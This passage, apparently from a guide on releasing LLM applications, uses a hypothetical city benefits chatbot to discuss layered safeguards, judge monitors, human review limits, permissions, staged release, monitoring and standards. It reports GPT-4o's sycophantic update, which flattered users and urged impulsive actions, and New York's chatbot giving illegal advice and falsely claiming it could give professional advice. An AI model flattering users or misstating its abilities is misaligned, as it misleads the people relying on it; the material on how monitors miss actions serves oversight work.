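If the second filter also catches 80% of unsafe answers and its errors are unrelated to the first filter's, it will catch 64 of the 80 that the first filter missed, leaving 16. If it catches only half of them, 40 will remain, and if it misses all the same answers as the first filter, all 80 will remain. Two filters with unrelated errors would also wrongly block about 1,158 good answers, compared with 588 for one filter.

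Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards miss the same things, using 560 agent actions that ought to be stopped. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time. The actual figure was 5.2%, so the second judge caught only about half of what the first let through. Combining a judge with a set of fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, but the pair missed only 1.3%, about what unrelated errors would produce.

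The rules had an advantage because their developers had tuned them on some of these cases and added rules after seeing failures in others. They missed 53% of a set they did not target. The study also did not test attacks adapted to the safeguards. Still, the result makes sense, since a pattern-matching program and a language model process text differently and should be less likely to fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites similar evidence from programming, where a majority vote among programs written by five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

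A safeguard's score on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. Yang tested an extra pack of rules that cut the rule set's misses by 20%, but the pack caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. If the software firm's tests have identified the 80 answers that its first filter let through, it can run a proposed second filter on them to see how many it catches.

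The figures also depend on what counts as a catch. Some judges referred doubtful actions to a person, which works only if that person notices the problem. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether these referrals counted as successes.

### How well people catch mistakes

People can review every output before it takes effect, only a sample, or only the cases a filter refers to them. Version B relies on review of every output, since an official decides every claim, and EU law will require human oversight of this version. An official can have information the model lacks and can be held to account, but still has to spot the wrong recommendation among many good ones.

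Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence that people approve too readily. The company hired 1,053 testers for a programming study in which they had to approve or refuse an agent's commands. Partway through each session, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

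The testers tended to catch the same commands as the filter. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the filter missed, but would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the filter's. Adding human review to the filter therefore reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The filter's 89% figure applies to obvious dangers. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a repost attributed to the outlet Machine Heart, reports that an outside test on 128 ambiguous cases found a miss rate of 81%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence against routine click-through approval, but it didn't test careful review by someone with time to investigate.

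Expert reviewers catch more wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The setting was artificial, because the first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. If Version B made 50 wrong recommendations a month and officials did as well as the very experienced radiologists, they would correct about 23.

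A person can do worse with the application than without it. In a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice helped considerably, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were unaided. According to the same article, people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and adding explanations doesn't reliably help.

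### The time that real checking takes

If a caseworker spent two minutes checking each of Version A's 20,000 answers, the work would take 667 hours a month, roughly the hours of four full-time employees. Reviewing only the 908 blocked answers would take about 30 hours and could recover many of the 588 good answers among them. But it wouldn't catch the 80 unsafe answers that the filter let through.

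Reviewers who check less of the material miss more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave AI reviewers short financial briefs with nine figures each, some containing a planted error, and limited how many figures they could look up. They caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Human reviewers may be better or worse at choosing which figures to check, but each check takes them time too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity, and notes that rules requiring human oversight tend to be written on the assumption that this won't happen.

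Some evidence from hospitals suggests that reviewers do not always approve a model's output too readily. Language models in several hospital systems now draft replies to patients' messages for staff to edit and send. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also wrote drafts for messages that never received a reply, which gave staff more to read for no benefit. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in real-world trials nearly always edited the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, reported in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), found that drafts often missed clinical context and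 could add editing work.

These clinicians apparently read the drafts carefully, perhaps because their names went on the replies, but this took up much of the time the drafts were supposed to save. Similarly, Version B may not halve the time the city's officials spend on a claim if every recommendation is properly checked.

The case for human review is strongest where reviewers have expertise, time and the power to refuse. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. In its experiment, a lead researcher's refusal to publish a flawed study counts as a success. That is sensible in research, where abandoning a bad paper harms few people. But an official who rejects a sound recommendation may leave an eligible family without rent support, so the benefits office has to count wrong refusals too.

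*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists four ways a reviewer can be present but useless: they may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. Version B could show the income record beside the relevant rule, so that an official can check the main figure in seconds. It could also withhold its recommendation until the official has recorded a first opinion. Asking officials to make fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though some of those rejections may be matters of taste.

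Officials may approve most recommendations because most are right, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless. To check how well they catch mistakes, the office can mix training cases containing known errors into their ordinary work throughout the day and count how many errors they find. Without such a test, the office has no basis for assuming that their review reduces Version B's error rate by any particular amount.

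### How developers oversee their own agents

Programmers might be expected to supervise software well. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use agents that write and change code. The developers set limits before starting, planned the work with the agent, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it closely, partly because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. Afterwards, many relied on shortcuts:

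- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar to them.

One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Models often make the same mistakes, so that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because developers could have to review the code again each time the agent corrected it. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, so the findings may not apply to other workplaces or newer agents. But benefits officials have less technical knowledge than developers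 and may have even more reason to take shortcuts.

The developers set many of their limits before the agent did anything. Some listed actions it must never take, such as deleting certain files, and others ran it in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can't affect anything outside.

For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies, 15 of them twice. Participants tended to ask early on whether a language model would be a tool under a person's control or a teammate that shared in the judgement. The distinction affected who made decisions, who was accountable, how people supervised the work, how they explained errors, and whether the organisation would accept the arrangement.

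Participants were generally comfortable with models used as tools. They hesitated to use models as teammates because nobody could say clearly who was responsible for the outcome, although they liked doing so for brainstorming, where a person still made the final judgement. To keep a model in the role of a tool, teams narrowed its tasks or added review steps. One engineer said the breakthrough came from making the role clearer, not from making the model better. Some teams abandoned projects they expected to perform well because they couldn't make the model's role clear.

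The interviews show what large companies find acceptable, which may differ from what is safe. Version B is nominally a tool because the official decides. But if officials approve nearly everything without checking, the model effectively decides and the official mainly takes the blame. A clear role helps only if working conditions allow people to perform it.

### Limiting what the application can do

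A filter has to catch each bad request and a reviewer has to notice each bad answer, but a permission enforced by ordinary code can make the harmful action impossible. If Version B's income tool takes the case number from the file the official has open, and ignores any number the model supplies, the model can't use that tool to fetch a neighbour's records, even if it has been completely fooled.

The benefits office could set limits like these:

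| Limit on | Version A | Version B | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Explains the rules but never tells residents whether they qualify | Handles rent support only | Other questions go to the telephone line |
| Users | Caps the number of messages per visitor | Gives officials access only to their own caseload | People sharing a library computer may reach the cap; covering for a sick colleague takes an extra step |
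| Data | Uses approved leaflets and no case files | Fetches only the records needed for the open case | Version A can't tell residents how their claim is progressing |
| Actions | Links to the form but can't submit it | Saves a draft but can't change the case file | Residents and officials do more of the work |

Agents may also need a limit on how much they can do alone. Bensalem and colleagues propose adapting an agent's autonomy, its permitted tools and the number of steps before a checkpoint to the conditions. Simple versions are already common. Most deployed agents in a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues worked within a ten-step limit, and Claude Code's filter hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

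Developers can set stricter limits on actions that can't be undone. Anthropic lets Claude Code read files and edit files inside the user's project without a filter check, because reading changes nothing and programmers can reverse the edits. The filter checks commands and actions that reach outside the project. Similarly, Version B could draft a letter freely but need an official's confirmation before sending it.

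Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and tasks that need network access break the isolation. Users also loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. At the benefits office, an administrator should therefore control Version B's permissions, and officials need a quick way to request an exception, because they may otherwise start pasting records into another chatbot.

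Permissions can't prevent mistakes within the permitted task. Version A can still misread the appeals leaflet it needs to access, and an official authorized to open a file can still accept a wrong recommendation about it. Narrowing the scope can also move harm to where the team doesn't see it, since a resident whom the chatbot sends to an overloaded telephone line may still miss the deadline. After adding any safeguard, the team should retest the whole application, with plenty of ordinary questions, and follow up with some of the residents the chatbot turns away to see whether they got help.

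## Approving a release and monitoring it afterwards

Version A will give some wrong answers even with filters, reviewers and narrow permissions, so somebody has to decide whether residents should use it anyway. The software firm wants to be paid and the project manager has promised a launch date, so neither is well placed to decide. The head of the benefits office is a better choice because they are responsible for what happens to claimants and can refuse without losing a contract.

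### Who approves a release

Large companies divide this work between several groups. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the company's new models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Risk experts separately review products that use the models, and various forums review application launches.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a process that runs roughly like this:

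1. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and software uses the answers to select the requirements it must meet.
2. The product team identifies risks, tests for them and adds safeguards.
3. The product gets an extra "Sensitive Uses" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.
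4. Assessment teams check the test results and safeguards before release.

Version B would need the extra review because it helps decide who receives benefits. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 of these extra reviews and nearly 2,500 general reviews of generative AI products and features. The company clearly uses the process, but judging how strict it is requires knowing how many products the reviewers delayed, changed or stopped.

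Microsoft also separates the people who build its products from those who check them. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), a vice-president in each group is accountable for following the company's AI policies, and the central red team works independently of product teams. Microsoft staff who deploy another company's application must record the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead. The city should adopt this last rule. If a fault later causes a family to lose its rent support, the record will show whether the approver knew about it.

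The benefits office also needs to decide in advance how to settle disagreements about release, because without a rule for unresolved objections, a release tends to go ahead on schedule despite them. Failing a hard gate would block release automatically. In less clear cases, a tester could object in writing, and the head of the office would have to answer in writing before approving the release. If the tester still disagreed, the city's chief executive could decide, and only staff would use the chatbot in the meantime.

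### Checklists and safety arguments

No approver can read thousands of test results, so the team has to condense them, and one way is to use a checklist. In *A State-of-the-practice Release-readiness Checklist for Generative AI-based Software Products*, Patel, Boucher and colleagues (2024) compiled one from 65 blog posts, talks and other industry sources by 44 organisations. They stopped searching for sources in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Earlier checklists from Google and Microsoft dealt with traditional machine learning.

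The researchers found 31 challenges, covering everything from training a model to running it. Reliability came up most often, though companies may not write publicly about their worst problems. The checklist is now partly a historical document. It discusses moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, for example, and recommends having a model assess its own answers. Much of it still applies, and a version for the benefits chatbot might ask:

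- Have we tested the whole application, including with people trying to break it?
- Does the model receive the right leaflets with each question?
- What stops a hostile user from overriding the instructions?
- Does a filter remove identity numbers?
- Have we retested every prompt since the model last changed?

A list like this is quick to use and helps a team notice work it has forgotten. But it doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so a team can tick the first item after 30 tests or 3,000. A team can also tick all five items when the chatbot is still giving users last year's appeal deadline.

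A written safety argument, which engineers call a safety case, has to explain why the work is enough. It states a claim, presents the evidence and gives the reasoning that connects them. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. One part of an argument for Version A could look like this:

| Part | Content |
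|---|---|
| Claim | Version A gives a wrong deadline in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations about appeals |
| Evidence | The release version answered 3,000 different appeals questions, and caseworkers found no wrong deadlines |
| Reasoning | A clean run of that length makes a higher failure rate unlikely, provided the questions resemble residents' own and the leaflets stay correct. The questions came from telephone records, and a named official updates the leaflets before any deadline changes |
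| Known weakness | Residents may write to a chatbot differently from how they speak on the telephone |
| What would invalidate it | A new model, a change in the appeals rules, or real conversations unlike the test questions |

The full argument would need similar parts for crisis messages, leaked claims and residents who write in a second language. A sceptical reader can question any step, for instance by asking how many of the 3,000 questions came from people who had already missed a deadline. The last row also shows what the office should monitor after release.

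Safety arguments take longer to write than a checklist, and the people writing them can assume from the start that the application is safe. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that those preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, which turned the work into a paperwork exercise. The benefits office should therefore ask someone outside the project to try to refute the argument. It could limit safety arguments to the few failures that would cause serious harm and use the checklist for the rest.

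### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had plenty of evidence before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but weighed it badly. The model ran in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, and safety tests that could block a launch. Experienced staff talked to the model in sessions they called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test.

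The automated results were generally good, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. The company had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague concerns, and it decided to launch the update.

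The A/B test was a poor way to check for sycophancy because people often enjoy being agreed with, so their approval helped to hide the problem. User approval had probably also helped to cause it. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for replies that earned a thumbs-up from users, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

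The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced changes to its approval process:

- Problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality can block a launch, even if staff can't measure them precisely and the A/B results look good.
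- The release process will include tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI made these promises a week after the rollout, so they don't show how later decisions went. The first promise is also hard to apply, because testers can usually find something they dislike, and a company that stopped whenever one of them felt uneasy might never release anything. To judge how much weight to give the testers' concerns, OpenAI would need to count how often they had worried about updates that turned out fine. Still, another week of testing would have been a reasonable delay for a product with 500 million users.

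The benefits office could face the same choice. Residents would probably give high ratings to a chatbot that made them feel sure of getting help with rent. If a caseworker thinks the replies sound too encouraging, the head of the office could ask for ten examples and have staff compare the tone of each with the applicant's real chance of getting help. This would take an afternoon and let the team test the caseworker's impression.

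### New York City's business chatbot

OpenAI withdrew its update within days. New York City kept a faulty chatbot online for almost two years after reporters exposed it.

New York City launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The Mayor's Office presented it as a pilot in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was telling businesses they could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York City. It also told landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which is illegal there except in rare circumstances.

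Mayor Eric Adams said the following week that the chatbot would stay online while staff fixed it, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). One of his advisers compared it to the online map service MapQuest, which also made mistakes early on and then improved. The city added a more prominent warning that the chatbot was a "beta" product (an unfinished test version) and told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could give professional business advice, it answered yes.

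A recording of a panel discussion that month suggests how officials had approached the launch. The city's small business commissioner mentioned the Air Canada chatbot and said that government could not risk losing people's trust that way "even one time". A contractor who worked on the chatbot recalled that the commissioner's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?" He said concerns were something to work through but not a reason to slow down. Both men were promoting the product, so their remarks may not fully reflect the internal debate.

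The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. But in March 2025, it expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) examined how users rated the chatbot that the office ran. The auditors and the office drew opposite conclusions from much the same feedback. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the ratings were negative, while the office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses.

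Neither figure is an error rate. The auditors' figure covers only people who gave a rating, and they may have been unusually annoyed. The technology office's figure counts everyone who said nothing as satisfied.

The technology office also claimed that more than 95% of answers were accurate. The auditors found that the office had based this figure on the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. Using all the questions, they calculated rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August. The city would have had a more reliable figure than any of these if people who knew the rules had read a few hundred conversations chosen at random.

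In their own tests, the auditors found that the chatbot refused a question about business rubbish collection, then answered it in detail when they asked again. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the reply. The auditors recommended structured red teaming. The technology office replied that it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The office had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta.

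In January 2026, New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who faced a budget gap, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that ending it could save around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended. A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporters' findings, so the chatbot's unlawful answers also contributed to the decision.

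There were reasons to keep the chatbot online in 2024. Real questions help developers improve a product, and the reporters had shown what the chatbot would say but not that businesses had acted on it. The city could still have blocked questions about employment and housing law while it worked on the answers. Its "pilot" and "beta test" ran for more than two years, and none of the failures the reporters found led the city to end either. The benefits office should decide before launch how long its trial will last and which results would end it.

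### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the number of people harmed by faults that testing missed. For Version A, the stages might be:

1. For a month, front-desk staff use the chatbot while answering calls, and check each reply before passing it on.
2. The website offers it to 5% of visitors, or about 1,000 conversations a month, and caseworkers read them all.
3. The share rises to 25% and then to everyone, with a fresh approval at each step.

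Microsoft took a similar approach with Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings. It offered the agent through an early-access programme in March 2026 and released it generally in June. Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, first to selected adults in the United States, because it had done its user research with that group. The benefits office could likewise start with the languages and benefits it has tested most thoroughly.

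Each stage can miss faults. Staff know the official names of benefits and would notice a wrong deadline, so their month of use is weak evidence of how well the chatbot will serve a confused resident. A trial with a small share of the public is more realistic, but it may not reveal rare faults. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that it will give none in a trial of 1,000 conversations. The trial should therefore not replace the earlier tests.

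When a new version replaces an old one, the office can compare them on live traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 1% to 2%, caseworkers would have to mark about 2,300 conversations with each version. For changes that could cost someone a benefit, it would be safer to run the new version in the background. Residents see only the old version's replies, and staff compare these with the new version's replies to the same questions. This works well for first questions but less well for follow-ups, because the resident is responding to a reply that the new version didn't write.

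Before residents start using the chatbot, the office should write down the conditions under which it would withdraw the chatbot, because after release everyone involved will have reasons to delay withdrawing it.

| What happens | Immediate action | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals another person's claim | Switch it off | Any member of staff on duty |
| It gives a routine reply to someone who mentions suicide | Switch it off | Any member of staff on duty |
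| It gives a wrong appeal deadline | Block appeals questions and trace the residents affected | Duty manager |
| Wrong answers exceed the threshold in a monthly sample | Return to the previous stage or version | Head of the benefits office |
| The telephone line can't cope with the people it refers | Reduce the share of visitors who see it | Duty manager |

Staff should be able to switch the chatbot off without asking permission, but only the person who approved the release should be able to switch it back on. Staff should also practise switching it off, because a city that has never tried may find that nobody has the password. Even OpenAI, which controlled its whole system, took about a day to return to its previous model.

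### What to monitor

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 for NIST AI 800-4, the US standards institute's March 2026 report on monitoring. The first was for 33 federal staff, the second for 26 outside experts and the third for 157 people from the institute's AI consortium. The report gives the total as more than 250, but these figures add up to 216. The team also reviewed 23 published papers, plus others that these cited or participants suggested. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. Participants had already criticised a draft of these categories.

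| Category | What it covers | What the office could watch in Version A |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Wrong answers in a random sample that caseworkers mark |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Slow replies, outages and failed document searches |
| Human factors | How people use and understand it | Residents who telephone afterwards because the reply confused them |
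| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to obtain other people's claims |
| Compliance | Laws and internal rules | Whether every conversation begins with the notice that residents are talking to AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether fewer eligible families claim help with rent |

The categories overlap, but using them would keep an office from monitoring only its server. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the extracts from papers, while security was more prominent in the papers. The researchers suggest that human factors may be relatively neglected. That seems plausible, although different participants or papers could have produced a different balance.

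The gaps they found affect nearly every category. Information sharing is poor, and organisations lack trusted guidance on what to measure and how to respond when a measurement looks wrong. Monitoring costs money, qualified staff are hard to find, and companies under pressure to launch have little reason to look for problems. Logs may also be scattered across several systems.

The most awkward gap in monitoring a benefits chatbot is that the office may learn late, or never, whether an answer was correct. Version A's logs could show a polite conversation with a satisfied resident who misses an appeal deadline three weeks later. The office can look for such cases by asking on the form for late appeals, "Where did you find the deadline?" It could also telephone some of the residents who agreed to a follow-up call.

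Ratings are a weaker guide. Workshop participants warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, which is consistent with New York's 70 ratings from more than 2,200 questions. Participants also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. For example, if the city paid the software firm a bonus for fewer complaints, the firm could earn it by making the complaints button harder to find.

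Logs can also be incomplete. Outside researchers told Microsoft that attackers could use its Copilot assistant to open files without the access appearing in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft could check for harm only because a second logging system had recorded the activity. It searched more than 90 million records, found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the fault. In Version B, officials open income records through a connected tool, so the city should compare the application's log with the one kept by the records system.

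### When the supplier changes the model

When developers update an ordinary software library, they usually try to keep existing programs working. Patel and colleagues point out that prompts have no such guarantee, so a prompt written for one model may fail with the next. They advise testing every prompt against example questions when the model changes.

The city may not hear about the change. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. Faults in a supplier's servers, like those at Anthropic in 2025, can also change the answers while the model's name stays the same.

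Contracts can reduce this risk. The city should ask for a fixed version of the model, advance notice of its replacement, and a period when both versions are available. The overlap gives the software firm time to retest and lets it switch back if the new model does worse. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it still had it, but a customer can't return to a model its supplier has retired.

Because some changes go unannounced, the firm should also run a fixed set of perhaps 100 test questions every day, rather than wait until the answers seem worse.

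There is no agreed schedule for retesting. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether events or dates should trigger a retest, and using both probably makes sense for a benefits office.

| Trigger | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Repeat all tests, then release in stages again |
| The firm edits the system prompt or a filter | Repeat the hard-gate tests and a broad set of ordinary questions |
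| The city changes a rule or leaflet | Test questions about that benefit, including claims under the old rule |
| The office adds a topic, a language or a new group of users | Draw up a new list of risks, test for them and seek a new approval |
| Staff confirm a serious failure | Test that question, similar ones and all the hard gates after the repair |
| Daily or monthly results get worse | Find the cause before changing anything, then retest |
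| Six months pass without a full test | Repeat all tests with new questions |

New York's decision to add general city services in 2025 is an example of the fourth trigger. That summer, the technology office analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to answer, and found that it had failed to answer 23 about government services and programmes, including five about childcare.

Full retests are expensive, so an office that has to repeat every test may put off useful updates, including security fixes. Automated tests can do most of the checking, with caseworkers reading only the answers about deadlines, eligibility and crises. If a supplier retires the old model before the tests are finished, the city should switch the chatbot off until they are.

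### Reporting incidents

Staff who discover a serious failure need to know what to do next. Microsoft has written response plans for 13 kinds of AI incident and rehearses them. In 2025 its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. It classified 28% of those cases as not vulnerabilities. The benefits office will get far fewer reports, but it should still expect false alarms and assign one person to sort the reports.

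An incident report for Version A should include the question and reply, the time, the versions of the model and documents, and an estimate of how many residents received the same answer. It should also state what staff did to stop the failure and who has informed the residents. The office should record near misses, such as a wrong deadline that a caseworker caught during the staff trial, in the same way, because the next person to ask might not have a caseworker checking the answer.

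Reporting outside the city is less straightforward. EU law will require providers of high-risk systems such as Version B to report serious incidents, but Version A probably won't be covered. Rao and colleagues found that public incident databases each use their own criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. Some workshop participants didn't know where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Organisations also have little incentive to publicise their failures.

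Small harms spread across many people are especially easy to miss. If 2,000 residents each lose €10 because the chatbot left out a minor allowance, nobody may complain, and no single conversation will look like an incident. The office could find the loss only by comparing claims from before and after the launch, and even then a change in the economy might explain the difference.

### Monitoring without spying on residents

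Monitoring works best with complete conversations, but these may describe a resident's debts, illness or divorce. Removing names and identity numbers helps, but it isn't always enough. A message that mentions triplets and a flooded flat on a named street can identify the sender without a name. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of activity can also identify someone, and that software for detecting personal data misses some sensitive material.

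Removing more detail from the record makes it less useful. A tool that reports only that 12% of conversations concerned appeals protects residents' privacy well, but a caseworker can't use it to find a wrong deadline. The researchers quote a source that calls this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. The law can also prevent organisations from sharing logs that contain personal data, so the software firm may be unable to send its model supplier the conversation that would explain a fault.

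Deleting conversations quickly can also make complaints hard to investigate. Suppose residents have 28 days to appeal and the office deletes everything after 30. A resident who acted on a wrong deadline from the chatbot may not complain until the sixth week, after the office has deleted the conversation. If the service is anonymous, the office also can't warn people that the chatbot misinformed them.

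The office could keep full conversations for six months, restrict access to a few trained staff and record each time they open one. It could also let residents leave a telephone number for corrections, and store it separately. The notice at the start of the chat should explain all this in two or three sentences, although some residents will then hold back details the chatbot needs to answer correctly.

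Some checks need no personal data. The daily test questions are invented, and staff can compare the leaflets in the knowledge base with the current rules without reading any conversations. The office should use these checks wherever they are enough, and read residents' conversations only to find what the checks would miss, such as questions that nobody thought to test.

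## Shared standards and testing tools, and the dispute over a common test

Suppose two software firms bid to build Version A. One sends the city an ISO certificate for how it manages AI. The other sends a report from an automated testing tool, in which its chatbot resisted 98% of attacks. The city can't use these to compare the bids, because the certificate covers a firm's procedures and the report covers a chatbot's replies. Neither would help the city estimate how often residents will get a wrong appeal deadline.

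Developers can now adopt standards for managing their work, guidance on testing, shared benchmarks and free software that runs tests. These save the benefits office some work, but in most cases it still has to set its own threshold for release.

### Standards for managing the work

Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit its own work and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify the system. The standard is meant for organisations of any size or type, so the software firm and the benefits office could each hold a certificate.

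The certificate covers how an organisation works and doesn't establish that any of its products is safe. A firm could set Version A's threshold for appeals questions at 90%, write down its reasons, review them every year and keep its certificate while one in ten of those answers was wrong. The certificate is still useful, because a firm with no record of who approved the last prompt change will struggle to trace a failure.

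ISO/IEC 42001 is also a poor route to compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires of providers. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. For example, wrongly refusing an applicant might pose little risk to the software firm's objectives but a large risk to the applicant.

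The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC produced EN 18286. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow it are now presumed to conform, so an authority that thinks a provider's quality system breaks the law has to prove it. The European Parliament's research service reported on 21 October that EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard under the Act.

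EN 18286 changes less for the benefits office than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims ("This standard changes everything"). The standard covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to control and document how they develop, test and maintain them. It isn't specific to any sector. If the software firm follows it, authorities will presume that the firm's quality system is adequate, but the firm must still show by other means that Version B is accurate enough. Version A probably isn't high-risk, so it doesn't need the standard.

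### The standards that are still missing

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, and these delays were one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. The quality management standard is finished, but the list also includes risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which matter more to someone deciding whether Version B is ready.

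In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The two bodies hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. If a draft does well in the public consultation, they will skip the usual final vote and save any comments for the next edition. This is faster, but a standard could be published with a real flaw that a claimants' group had already pointed out.

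The target looks hard to meet. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), dates from May 2026. In Germany, the public could comment on it until 11 November, according to the listing for the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). After a standard is published, the Commission still has to check it against the Act before citing it.

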